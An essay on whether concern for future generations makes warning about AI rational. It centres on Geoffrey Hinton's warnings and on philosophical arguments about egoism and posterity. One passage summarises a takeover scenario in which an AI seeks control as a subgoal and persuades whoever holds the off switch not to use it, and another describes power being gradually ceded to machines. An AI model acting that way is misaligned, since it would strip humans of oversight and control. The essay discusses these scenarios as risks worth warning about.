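# Is Concern for Future Generations a Rational Motive for Warning about AI?

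## The question and the kinds of motive it involves

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. He left Google in 2023 and has since spent much of his time warning that AI may one day escape human control. He repeated the warning in an interview that CBS (2025) aired on 26 April 2025, putting the risk at 10% to 20%, as CBS News reported in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. Business Insider reported that in the same interview Hinton said he was "kind of glad" to be 77, because he might not live to see the worst. In the autumn of 2026, at 78, he was still giving interviews on the subject.

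It makes sense for someone who fears for himself to be relieved that he is old. But if he feared only for himself, he would have less reason to warn others as he aged. Raising an alarm here means publicly warning of a serious harm in order to get others to prevent it. This takes time and effort, and some people give up friends or a job to do it. Why would anyone make such sacrifices to prevent something that will happen only after his death?

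Hinton gave up fairly little to speak out. He told Zhao (2025), who interviewed him for the business outlet TMTPost, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and only timed his exit from Google so that he could speak freely. He did put his reputation at some risk. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), his long-time media handler at Google gently told him that siding with people who predict doom could overshadow everything else he had achieved. He also only "might" miss the worst, since he thinks that AI smarter than people could arrive within ten years. His case is therefore the best-known example of the puzzle, though not the purest.

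### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about Hinton and people like him usually mix up three questions: whether it is rational to act out of concern for what happens after one's death, whether that concern is what motivates the people who warn, and whether the warning is true. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, a warning can be true or false whether it comes from a grandmother sincerely concerned for her grandchildren or a consultant who wants the fees.

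A public dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how easily the questions are confused. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong, that the 10–20% figure had no basis in science or research, and that such predictions do harm. Hinton answered that he was not predicting any particular event, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika reported both sides.

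Hinton is right that a 10% risk is worth a warning, even though nothing happens nine times out of ten. But the bus example doesn't show that 10% is the right number, and he called it a "wild guess", as Nolan noted in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Huang's complaint about harm is a separate issue, because whether a warning is true doesn't determine whether it does harm. Neither man's argument bears on why Hinton speaks.

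Philosophers commonly distinguish justifying reasons from motivating reasons. A justifying reason, which many of them call a normative reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is a consideration that actually moves a person to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks that will reduce child obesity. If ministers introduce the tax to reduce obesity, the same reason both justifies the tax and motivates them. If they introduce it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the reduction in obesity still counts in favour of the tax, but it isn't what motivated them.

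The fact that someone profits from warning about AI is evidence about their motive, but not about whether there is good reason to warn. Similarly, an excellent argument for protecting people not yet born is not evidence that anyone acts on it.

A person can rationally warn of a danger that turns out not to exist, provided the belief in it was reasonable at the time. In the usual example, Sam orders a gin and tonic, and the barman hands him a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Philosophers disagree about whether Sam has a reason to drink it. Some hold that he has none because only the facts count, while others hold that his reasonable belief gives him one. But even those who think only the facts count can grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that Sam acts rationally when he lifts the glass.

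A justifying reason can also be outweighed. You might have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny, but a stronger reason to keep quiet because it will embarrass a guest. The claim that the welfare of later people is a reason to warn about AI is therefore fairly modest, and most people would accept it. It is harder to determine whether that reason outweighs the drawbacks of warning.

### Five motives

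At least five motives could lead someone to raise an alarm about AI, and Hinton's interviews contain material on all of them.

Fear for oneself is the simplest motive. Hinton told CBS that he spreads his savings over several banks in case of AI-powered cyberattacks (PPC Land, 2025). This protects only Hinton, and he can do it without telling anyone. Frightened people often have easier options than persuading governments. When they do speak up, their words may not show whom they fear for. Mediafax reported in *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* that in September 2026 a former employee of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote that AI could kill "all of us", which includes both the writer and everyone else.

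Another motive is love of one's own descendants. When The Telegraph asked Hinton in October 2026 whether he feared the future of AI, he said "Yes, because I have children", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

Impartial concern gives everyone's welfare equal weight, whatever their tie to oneself. A clear expression of it is the sentence that hundreds of experts signed in May 2023, with Hinton at the top of the list. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Fortune, 2023), and mentions no family, country or generation. The signatories endorsed a justifying reason, though, and their motives may have differed a good deal. They included Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, builds AI systems.

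The legacy motive is the wish to be remembered well after death, or to leave something good behind. Hinton disclaims the wish to be remembered. "I don't really care about my legacy," he told Toronto Life, adding that the best use of a good reputation is to squander it. But he may still want to leave something good behind. In January 2026 he told the BBC that it made him very sad to have put his life into something now so dangerous (quoted in The Indian Express, *‘They will wipe us out’*). He seems to care how his life's work turns out, though he also said that he would make the same decisions again.

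Lastly, people can warn to gain money or status. Speaker agencies approached Hinton in the summer of 2023, and he tried one paid speech "just to see what it's like", choosing the offer with the biggest fee. The agencies came to him after he had gone public, so the fee is weak evidence about why he did so. It does show that a market for warnings exists, and someone who entered the field later would have known about it.

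Hinton also speaks of duty. In a 2026 documentary, he says that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he must use it for this cause, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. Duty can be part of several of the motives above, because a person can feel a duty to his children, to the public or to people who do not exist yet.

If the warner is certain to die before the harm arrives, fear for oneself can't be the motive. Love of descendants and impartial concern are as strong as before, and so is the legacy motive in anyone who cares how things go after death. Gain also remains a possible motive, because the fees and the attention arrive while the warner is alive to enjoy them. So the fact that someone warns of a harm he will not live to see rules out only one of the five motives. It doesn't prove altruism, because the warning is consistent with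 both selflessness and self-promotion.

### Children are not future generations

Politicians and campaigners often mention "our children" and "future generations" together. Strictly speaking, future generations are people not yet born, whoever their parents are. Hinton's two children are adults whom he adopted in the 1990s and who were living in his house in 2023, so when he says he is afraid because he has children, his fear is for people already alive.

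A parent's fear for their children and a concern for the unborn can lead people to support different policies. A father who cares only about his own children might be delighted with a policy that only delays a dangerous technology by seventy years, since they will have lived out their lives by then. The same policy does little for someone who cares about the people of the next century. Conversely, a campaigner with no children may still care a great deal about the unborn.

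The timing of the harm also matters. If people lose control of AI within two decades, most of those harmed are already alive, and ordinary love for existing people extends to them. Concern for the unborn would then be mainly about people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether never existing is a loss to anyone.

### The harm in question

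This report is about warnings that humans could lose control of AI systems, with effects up to and including human extinction, rather than warnings about other harms such as unemployment, fraud and automated weapons. In Hinton's account, people give a system a goal, and the system needs to set its own subgoals to pursue it effectively. Gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. A system much more intelligent than its makers could then persuade the person with the off switch not to use it. David Duvenaud, a colleague of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, told Toronto Life about a slower route, in which companies and states hand over one decision after another because the machine does the job better, until people no longer hold the positions that matter. People could lose control in this way without going extinct.

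Hinton considers people's misuse of AI more urgent than a takeover by AI. He told CBS that he talks mainly about takeover because people had dismissed it as science fiction and he wanted to use his reputation to say otherwise. The type of harm matters to the question of motive, because a warning about next year's cyberattacks protects the warner along with everybody else and so needs no special explanation.

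### A test for a rational warning

Economists and political scientists have long worried about a similar puzzle, which is why anyone votes. The chance that one vote decides an American presidential election is at best about 1 in 10 million, as Gelman (2005) put it in *Why vote?*, and the trip to the polling station takes time. He wrote the decision as

U = p × B − C

where U is the net value of voting, p the chance of casting the deciding vote, B the benefit if the better candidate wins, and C the cost of the trip. If B covers only what the voter personally stands to gain, then p × B comes to almost nothing and voting looks foolish.

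Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, argued that the sum changes for people who also care about others. Gelman repeated the reasoning in Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008). In a larger country, p, the chance that one vote decides the election, is smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters. The voter's personal benefit stays the same, so p times that benefit approaches zero. But the benefit to everyone grows with the population, which offsets the fall in p, so in Gelman's words, "you can be rational without being selfish." In symbols, let p be k/N for N voters and a constant k, s the voter's own gain, b the average gain per person, and a the fraction of full weight that the voter gives to a stranger. If the population is about proportional to N, and k absorbs the difference in units between the terms, p × B is roughly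 ks/N + kab. Only ks/N fades as N grows.

The same test applies to warnings. Given a person's aims, warning is rational if the chance that it helps, multiplied by what is at stake according to those aims, outweighs its downsides. A warning helps only if the danger is real and speaking up makes the difference in averting it. The downsides include any harm to other people that the warner cares about, and Huang's complaint concerns this kind of harm.

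Whether a warning is worth making can depend heavily on the warner's aims, as an invented example shows. Suppose a warner gives up $100,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If she counts only her own life, and values it at $10 million, the warning is worth $10 to her. If she expects to be dead by then, it is worth nothing. But if she also gives each of 8 billion strangers one ten-thousandth of the weight she gives herself, the warning is worth about $8 million, so even this slight concern for others is enough to justify giving up the $100,000.

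This reasoning should make a reader a little suspicious, and many philosophers who write about voting doubt that such a small chance of changing the result justifies going to the polls. When the stakes include extinction, almost any chance above zero is enough to justify acting, so someone warning about AI could excuse nearly anything by making up a number. Vote counts at least give some basis for estimating the chance that one vote matters. Nobody can calculate the chance that a newspaper interview will matter, and it varies enormously with the speaker. Within months of leaving Google, Hinton had dined with the Canadian prime minister and briefed advisers in Downing Street, which most people who worry about AI will never do.

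He also has to believe that something can still be done, because if p is zero, no stake is large enough. In Las Vegas in 2023, he admitted he had no solutions and was not sure any existed. Three years later, TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reported his gut feeling that "we're still in control" and that a big effort might work. He already planned to retire, so he gave up little by warning, and even a very small p would be enough for him if other people's lives count in B at all.

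The test assumes that the "if" clause is true. A rational egoist, who holds that a person acts rationally only by doing what is best for himself or herself over a whole life, would say they do not.

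## The view that only a personal stake makes an alarm rational

A rational egoist gives no weight to the lives of strangers. On this view, a man who expects to die before AI does any damage has no reason to spend his last years warning about it, unless he enjoys doing so or profits from it.

Few people would admit to living this way, but the theory has a long history. The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote four chapters against it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), yet acknowledged that most people had believed it for more than two thousand years. He thought religion explained much of this. If wrongdoers go to hell, doing right is also the best way to look after yourself, so believers never have to choose between doing right and looking after themselves.

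### The egoist's case

Under what Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, a person should give equal weight to every part of her future. A pain forty years away counts for less if it is less likely, but not merely because it is far off. A 30-year-old who follows this theory therefore has good reason to worry about what AI might do to her at 70.

An egoist will usually cooperate, because people who break promises and never help anyone soon find that nobody helps them. But this argument works only for people who can repay her or retaliate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) points out, and people born after her death can't do either.

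The best-known defence of egoism comes from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher at Cambridge who was himself a utilitarian, which means he thought people should aim at the greatest total happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) asked how a utilitarian could convert an egoist by argument. If the egoist claims that his happiness is good from everyone's point of view, the utilitarian can answer that other people's happiness is just as good from that point of view. But the egoist can say only that his own happiness is the ultimate end for him. Sidgwick saw no way to argue him out of that position, because "the distinction between any one individual and any other is real and fundamental". He meant that each person is concerned with how their own life goes in a way that they are not concerned with how other people's lives go.

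Sidgwick found it reasonable to aim at everyone's happiness and reasonable to aim at one's own, and he held neither belief more strongly than the other. He called this the "dualism of the practical reason". It would do no harm if the same acts always served both aims, so he looked for something that would make them coincide. Law, public opinion and conscience help, and so does sympathy, since selfish people miss many of life's pleasures. But he thought the aims would still sometimes conflict, even with the greatest sympathy most people can now achieve. Someone asked to risk his life for the general good may not especially love the people he would save, and love for his own family may make him want to refuse.

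The egoist therefore gets a draw from Sidgwick. The view that *only* a personal stake makes an alarm rational requires a win.

### An inference about the people who warn

Rational egoism is easily confused with psychological egoism, the claim that each person's only ultimate aim is her own welfare. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. A psychological egoist holds that Pam ultimately wanted some benefit to herself, whether or not she knew it. Psychological egoism describes what motivates people, not what should motivate them.

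Someone who mixes the two theories might reason about AI like this:

1. It is irrational to raise an alarm about harm that one does not expect to live to see, unless one gains by raising it.
2. People do not in fact raise alarms about harm that they do not expect to live to see, unless they gain by raising them.
3. Some people are raising alarms about AI.
4. So these people expect the harm within their lifetimes, or they gain by the alarm.

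Premise 1 depends on rational egoism, and premise 2 depends on psychological egoism. The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 without premise 1. A rational egoist who rejects premise 2 could still reach the conclusion by assuming that the people who warn are rational by egoist standards. But that assumption needs support, because if Geoffrey Hinton expects to die before the harm arrives and gains nothing by speaking, a rational egoist should conclude that he is being irrational.

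Neither theory entails the other. A rational egoist can accept that soldiers sometimes throw themselves on grenades to save their friends, and think them foolish. A psychological egoist can hold that everyone pursues their own welfare without thinking this rational. Sidgwick, for example, argued at length that people desire many things besides their own pleasure, but still found rational egoism as reasonable as utilitarianism. Some philosophers have used psychological egoism to defend the claim that people ought to be egoists, but Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, reports that most reject this defence because it rests on too simple a picture of human behaviour.

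Premises 1 and 2 also assume that nothing that happens after your death can be good or bad for you, which not every egoist would accept. If self-interest consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, death does end it. But on what Parfit calls the Success Theory, a person's life goes well if her desires about her own life are fulfilled, whether or not she ever finds out. Parfit imagines that he works for fifty years to save Venice, and that a flood destroys the city after his death. On the Success Theory, the flood makes his life go worse because his life's work was in vain. Parfit thought both this claim and its denial were defensible. An egoist who accepts the Success Theory and helped to build modern AI could have a personal stake in what AI does in 2100.

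Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be weaker than it looks. An egoist buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. Likewise, a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe gives her some stake in preventing one, though she might prefer to let somebody else do the warning. So if she raised an alarm with nothing else to gain from it, that would show that she takes the chance of harm in her lifetime seriously, but not that she thinks the harm is likely or that she is right about the risk.

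### An attack from two sides

Parfit's main objection to rational egoism is that it oddly treats whose life a harm falls in as enormously important, but when in that life it falls as irrelevant. Suppose a woman of 30 fears an AI disaster, and she is an egoist who thinks that self-interest ends at death. By her theory, she should care as much about being hurt at 80 as about being hurt next week, allowing for the uncertainty. But if the disaster would come the day after her funeral and kill everyone she knew, she should not care at all.

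This leaves the egoist with two opponents. One is an impartial moralist, who gives no special place to any person or any time. The other holds what Parfit calls the Present-aim Theory. According to the version he prefers, people have most reason to do what would best fulfil their present desires, provided that they know the facts, are thinking clearly and don't have irrational desires. (Parfit departs here from David Hume, who thought a desire unreasonable only if it involved some mistaken belief.)

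In the argument Parfit calls the appeal to full relativity, the moralist asks the egoist why he should count his own happiness for more than anyone else's. The egoist answers that reasons can be relative to a person. If something will benefit me, that is a reason for me to do it, but it need not be a reason for you. The Present-aim theorist extends this answer to times, arguing that if something can be a reason for one person and not for another, it can also be a reason for that person at one time and not at another. People deciding what to do are always asking "What shall I do now?", and "now" picks out a time just as "I" picks out a person.

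The egoist could deny this and argue that reasons hold across time, so that if I will have a reason tomorrow, I already have it today. But the moralist can extend that argument from times to people and say that your reason to avoid pain is also a reason for me to help you avoid it. So whether the egoist accepts or denies the point, he gives one of his opponents the argument they need.

Parfit supports this with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values risk and strong emotions, but he expects that in twenty years he will value security and status. If self-interest consists in getting what one wants over a whole life, he must give those future values as much weight as his present ones, even if he now finds them contemptible. Parfit points out that the young man would then have to avoid signing petitions that might seriously embarrass his middle-aged self, unless signing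 was better when his whole life was weighed impartially. An idealistic AI researcher of 25 who expects to be a cautious executive at 50 would have to think about signing an open letter in the same way. Parfit considers it clearly irrational to give equal weight to values that one believes to be worthless.

This case is a problem only for egoists who define self-interest as the fulfilment of desires. An egoist who defines it in terms of pleasure and pain can answer that a pain at 50 will hurt the young man regardless of what he values today.

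He also replies, more generally, that the separateness of persons is a deeper fact than distance in time. I will feel my own pain at 80, but I will never feel yours. Parfit answered that the two relations differ in most respects but may still be alike in those that matter to rationality. It isn't irrational for two people to hold contradictory beliefs, or for one person to hold them at different times. Someone who thought AI harmless in 2016 and thinks it deadly in 2026 has only changed her mind. This shows that time can matter to rationality, but not that it matters as much as the difference between people when the question is whose pain to care about.

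Parfit went on to question whether persons are as separate as they seem. If surgeons transplanted half of your brain into one body and half into another, and both people woke up with your memories and goals, they couldn't both be you, because they would be two different people. Yet it seems reasonable for you to care specially about both. If so, memories and goals are what justify the special care. You might then have little of this special reason to care about yourself in old age, when few of your present memories and goals remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an egoist can reply that an unbroken chain of such connections is enough to justify special care, even if the two ends have little in common. Intuitions about this differ, and according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that they can settle the matter.

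Robert Adams did not find egoism plausible either, but he thought that Parfit asked too much of egoists. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, Adams (1989) could not see why people who find egoism intuitive need a special argument for treating persons and times differently. Parfit himself offered no argument for giving pain an importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus.

Adams is right that every theory has to start somewhere, but egoism starts from a claim that few people accept. If a child will drown unless I save her, an egoist has to hold that this alone gives me no reason to do so. By the same logic, if a machine will kill everyone in 2100, a man of 78 has no reason to warn anyone unless he has some stake of his own. It is also hard to explain why the distinction between me and everyone else matters when the boundaries of a family or a country do not.

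Parfit admitted that he couldn't prove egoism false. He imagined choosing a painful death to save several other people, even though he would feel no remorse if he refused and would have a good life ahead of him. An egoist must call this choice irrational. Parfit thought the wish to save the others was no less rational than the wish to look after himself, but he left readers to judge. He also offered a weaker conclusion, that when egoism and a rival theory conflict, it is rational to follow either. Even this is enough to defeat the view that only a personal stake makes an alarm rational. If Parfit's imagined sacrifice is no less rational than saving himself, it is hard to see why giving up some evenings to warn about AI would be irrational.

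### Do people act only for themselves?

The inference about people who warn about AI depends on psychological egoism, which is harder to defend. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, made the classic objection to it. People get satisfaction from helping others, but only because they already want the others to do well, so the satisfaction need not be their goal. If a woman feels relieved after warning the public about AI, her relief suggests that she wanted the public to know, but it doesn't show that she spoke in order to feel relieved.

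Sidgwick thought that Butler had overstated his case, since some pleasures, such as a pleasant smell, don't depend on any earlier desire. But he agreed that people often aim at things other than their own pleasure. A psychological egoist can also grant that people want particular things but insist that they want all of them for themselves. For example, someone who warns about AI may want to be *the one* who saved the world.

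Wills and life insurance are harder to explain as self-interest. A bequest might be an accident, because people don't know how long their savings will have to last, and a will can also keep heirs attentive while its owner is alive. But a father who insures his life for his children's benefit pays every month for money that will arrive only after he dies. Egoists usually reply that he is buying peace of mind. If that were all he wanted, he would accept a fake policy at half the price, along with a pill to make him forget it was fake, but most fathers would be appalled by the offer.

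The desire for posthumous fame causes a similar problem. As Sidgwick observed, people have given up their lives for it without imagining they would be around to enjoy it. Even someone who warns about AI only to be remembered well may be acting for something he will never experience.

The egoist can fall back on the claim that everyone unconsciously aims at pleasure. Sidgwick granted that this would be difficult to disprove, but thought it at least as difficult to prove. The egoist can also say that people always do what they most want and are therefore always self-interested. This makes psychological egoism true by definition and useless for explaining anyone's behavior, since a soldier who throws himself on a grenade would count as just as selfish as one who pushes a comrade onto it.

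The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested some of the egoist's explanations in experiments on people who felt strong empathy for someone in need. These people were no less likely to help when they had an easy way to escape the unpleasant feeling, or when they believed that nobody would find out what they had done. Their mood depended on whether the person still needed help, not on whether they had given it themselves, which counts against the idea that people mainly want to be the rescuer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the results "very bad news for psychological egoism", while allowing that someone might yet invent an egoistic explanation that fits them. However, Batson's participants were responding to a living person's needs, and people may feel much less for those who don't exist yet.

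The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a more modest theory, which he called predominant egoism. He held that people rarely act unselfishly, and typically do so when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when they are helping family, friends or a favourite cause. This seems about right for most people. Hinton gave up fairly little by speaking out, believes the stakes are enormous, and has children, so his warning would be unsurprising under Kavka's theory even if he expected to die before any of the harm occurred and made no money from it.

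## The view that caring about descendants is as rational as caring about oneself

When Hinton says he fears the future of AI because he has children, few people ask him for a further reason. An egoist would, because he doesn't see why Hinton should care what happens to his children after Hinton dies. But the egoist cares how he himself will be doing next year, and he couldn't prove that this is worth caring about either.

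### Aims and reasons

David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that people use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but reason alone never moves them to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to settle a debt. If he didn't care about the debt, the arithmetic wouldn't affect what he does.

Hume thought a desire or fear could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief that something exists, or if the person chose means that wouldn't achieve the end. Otherwise, he held, no preference conflicts with reason, not even preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" or accepting one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort. On this view, a woman who warns about AI can be wrong about the danger, or about whether her warning will reduce it, but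 it isn't irrational for her to care about the year 2100.

Hume also had an explanation for why looking after oneself seems so much more rational than other aims. He thought some desires are so calm that people mistake them for reason, and his examples include "the love of life, and kindness to children". A man paying into his pension and a man paying into his granddaughter's university fund may both feel that they are being sensible, but on Hume's account each is acting on a passion.

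The drawback of this defence is that it protects everyone's aims, including those of people who don't care about posterity at all. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made this explicit in *Internal and external reasons*. On his account, a person has a reason to do something only if it serves something he already cares about, or would come to care about by reasoning clearly from what he cares about now. Williams counted loyalties, values and long-term projects among the things people care about, and hoped that not all of these would be egoistic.

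Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family tells him he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and thinking clearly would not change this. Williams concluded that the family's claim is false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen joined.

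By the same logic, a man who doesn't care what happens after his death, and still wouldn't after thinking it through, has no reason to warn anyone about AI in 2100. People can call him selfish, but Williams thought calling him irrational was "bluff". The view can therefore show that caring about descendants is as rational as caring about oneself, but not that it is more rational than caring only about oneself.

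Williams pointed out that people can seldom be sure that someone lacks every relevant motive. A man who says he doesn't care about 2100 may have founded a school that he wants to last, or may never have pictured what losing control of AI would be like. Williams counts imagination as part of deliberation, so a vivid description might show the man that he had a reason all along.

Other philosophers think that some reasons apply to people whatever they care about. On their view, a man who could prevent human extinction by making a phone call has a reason to make it, even if he doesn't care whether humanity survives. Many readers will agree, but *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* points out that appeals to intuitions about particular cases don't convince anyone who lacks those intuitions. Someone warning about AI who already cares about later people doesn't have to settle this dispute, because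 both sides agree that she has a reason to warn.

Williams also considered public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who don't help to provide them. An egoist who wants someone to warn about AI will usually leave it to others, because his own warning will probably be useless or unnecessary. A fair-minded person may think that somebody has to do it and that there is no reason to excuse anyone in particular, so everybody should do their part. Williams saw nothing irrational in acting on this thought, even when one person's contribution is unlikely to be decisive.

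### How far love reaches

The philosopher John Passmore argued in *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974) that people can't love those they don't know, so nobody loves their grandchildren's grandchildren. But a woman who loves her grandchildren hopes that they will have grandchildren to love too. Passmore called this a chain of love, which runs into the distant future even though each person in it loves only the people close to them.

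This matters for the father who would be content to delay a dangerous technology by seventy years. If he wants for his daughter what she will want for herself, he has to care about the people she will love when she is old, some of whom will live long after the delay ends.

His concern for them will probably be weaker, though. Suppose that a parent gives each child a fraction w of the weight she gives herself, that her children will do the same for theirs, and that she cares in the same proportion about whatever her children care about. A descendant n generations away then gets a weight of w^n. If w is one half, a grandchild gets a quarter, and someone ten generations away gets about a thousandth. But if everyone has f children, there are also f^n descendants in that generation, so their combined weight is (fw)^n. With two children each and a w of one half, the total stays the same in every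 generation. If w is 0.4, the total falls by a fifth with each generation, to about a tenth after ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody's love follows a formula, but they show that concern for each descendant can shrink without the total vanishing.

In the long run, the chain mostly covers strangers' descendants too. Your grandchildren will also be the grandchildren of people you may not have met yet. If everyone had two children, your descendants would double with each generation, and after 33 generations, or roughly 900 years, they would outnumber the people alive today. Family lines must therefore cross long before that, and the distinction between your remote descendants and everyone else's largely disappears. In the near future the distinction remains. Love for a grandson in Toronto gives you no reason to protect a stranger's child in Dhaka, except that a disaster on the scale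 Hinton describes would kill both.

Passmore's account also applied to people without children, because it didn't depend on a family line. He thought that people who love a place, an institution or an activity also care about its future, as a childless teacher might care about her school's.

In this chain, each generation looks after the next and then hands over responsibility. This works well for a forest, but it fails if one generation does something irreversible. If people permanently lose control of AI in 2060, those alive in 2090 won't be able to look after the generation that follows them. Someone who believes this is possible can't leave the problem to her grandchildren.

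Some philosophers have proposed a chain of duties alongside the chain of love. Howarth (1992) argued in *Intergenerational justice and the chain of obligation* that people must provide for the children alive today, who will in turn have to provide for their own children. In *The Chain of Love and Duty*, Gheaus also starts from what people owe their own children.

### A world without successors

Perhaps people also care about the future of humanity in a way that doesn't depend on loving anyone in particular. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) used two thought experiments to argue that they do. By "afterlife" he meant the lives of other people after one's own death.

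In the doomsday scenario, you live a normal life span, but thirty days after your death an asteroid destroys the earth. Scheffler thought that few people would be indifferent to this just because they would already be dead. An egoist might say that people are troubled only by their own distress at the thought of it. But as Scheffler replied, they would have nothing to be distressed about if the event didn't already matter to them.

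Scheffler then asked how the news would affect the rest of your life. Someone looking for a cure for cancer would probably lose heart, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly. Much political activism would become pointless for similar reasons, and fewer people would want to have children. People unsurprisingly give up on goals they can't achieve, but Scheffler was more interested in their adopting goals they don't expect to live to see achieved. Cancer researchers, for example, keep working even though they know they may die before anyone finds a cure.

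In the doomsday scenario, however, everyone you love dies too, and this alone might explain your horror. Scheffler therefore turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for over 25 years. The infertility doesn't shorten anyone's life, but James imagined that most people would still sink into apathy and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler didn't insist on the details, but he found it plausible that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities and see less reason to pursue them. He called this the afterlife conjecture.

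Everyone alive today will die, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. Scheffler's infertile world differs only in that nobody is born to replace them. If people would find that a catastrophe, he concluded, then in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to them than their own survival or that of the people they love.

Self-interest could explain part of the reaction, since the last generation would grow old with nobody to feed or nurse them. But Scheffler found it incredible that they would face the end of humanity calmly even if they had robot carers. He also doubted that the shock of the news explained the reaction, because people who grew up knowing that they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start.

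All this is guesswork, as Scheffler acknowledged, and the novel is not evidence of how people would behave. Even if he is right about how they would feel, they might be mistaken to feel that way. Scheffler imagined offering them a drug that would make them falsely believe that humanity had a future. He expected them to see this as a poor substitute for a real one, which suggests they think the value of what they do depends on there really being successors. He was fairly sure they would be right about cancer research, but less sure about a historian's research on the Bulgarian army. Some things, such as relief from severe pain, would matter as much as ever.

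### Wolf, Frankfurt and Kolodny

The lectures were published as *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), with replies from other philosophers. According to John Cottingham's review of the book, Susan Wolf agreed that the prospect of extinction would be disorienting at first, but saw no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beautiful things, learn and help each other.

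Wolf and Scheffler discussed Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe will end in billions of years. Scheffler thought Alvy might have a point if the end were due shortly after his death. Wolf thought he should do his homework either way.

Scheffler had no real justification for treating the two cases differently. He suggested only that people can't fit billions of years into their everyday thinking, which explains why they aren't troubled but not why they shouldn't be. Wolf's position also avoids the problem that if the value of each generation's activities came entirely from the next, nothing would be worth doing for anyone, because some generation will be the last. At least some things must be worth doing for their own sake.

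But Wolf's objection doesn't undermine the case for warning about AI. She rejects the claim that what we do now would lose its point without successors, which is only one possible reason to want humanity to survive. If a life spent making music is worth living even when nobody comes afterwards, it is still reasonable to want more people to have such lives.

Harry Frankfurt questioned whether the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implied. According to Cottingham, he suggested that it may be little more than a desire natural selection gave people. Scheffler had considered a similar argument in the lectures, and said that an evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't show that it isn't really love. Hume would also have been unimpressed, because the fact that a desire evolved doesn't mean it rests on a false belief. If an evolutionary origin counted against the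 wish for humanity to survive, it would count equally against the fear of death, which presumably evolved too.

Niko Kolodny improved one of Scheffler's thought experiments. Scheffler had asked people to choose between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only person left on earth. He would choose to die sooner without hesitation, but mainly because a solitary life would seem worthless to him, so his choice was not good evidence of altruism. Kolodny changed the second option so that you live to old age among other people, and humanity dies out when you do. Scheffler included this version in a footnote and accepted that anyone who still chose to die sooner couldn't be doing so to avoid being alone. Someone who warns about a disaster that she expects to begin after her death is in a similar position, except that she usually gives up much less than years of life.

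The argument fits AI less well than it fits asteroids. Scheffler's scenarios make extinction certain, but Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20%. A cancer researcher who believes him would still think it 80% to 90% likely that there will be patients to cure, so she has a reason to want the risk reduced but little reason to abandon her work. People could also lose control of AI without dying out, and their successors might then be unable to continue what earlier generations cared about.

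Scheffler thought that a new species of nonhuman persons might be some consolation for the loss of humanity, but he doubted that it would be as good, and said much would depend on how their history was related to ours. In a later book he wrote that what matters to people is that the causal chain of generations continues. But Crocker (2021) argued that people would and should care about those who come later even if the causal links to them were very unfamiliar. Someone who agrees with Crocker may find replacement by AI less terrible than Scheffler would, provided that the AI systems had lives worth caring about.

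### Is this self-concern in disguise?

If your own projects lose their point without successors, wanting humanity to survive might seem like another way of looking after yourself. Scheffler said his argument showed people's dependence on future generations more than their altruism.

Scheffler's later book, *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), gives four kinds of reason to care about them. We have reasons of interest because many of our activities have value only if humanity survives, and reasons of love because we love humanity itself. We have reasons of valuation because friendship, jokes, singing and almost everything else that people value would die out with humanity. We have reasons of reciprocity because later people depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for the value of what we do.

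In her review of Scheffler's book, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves focused on reasons of interest. If these are reasons to look after oneself, she argued, giving them much weight is "somewhat grotesque", because it means thinking about how much better one will feel cycling to work when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler had rejected this reading. He wrote that people have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because those generations matter to them, and that those generations don't matter solely because people have that interest. Greaves replied that reasons of interest would then add nothing new, because the other reasons already cover the fact that later people matter.

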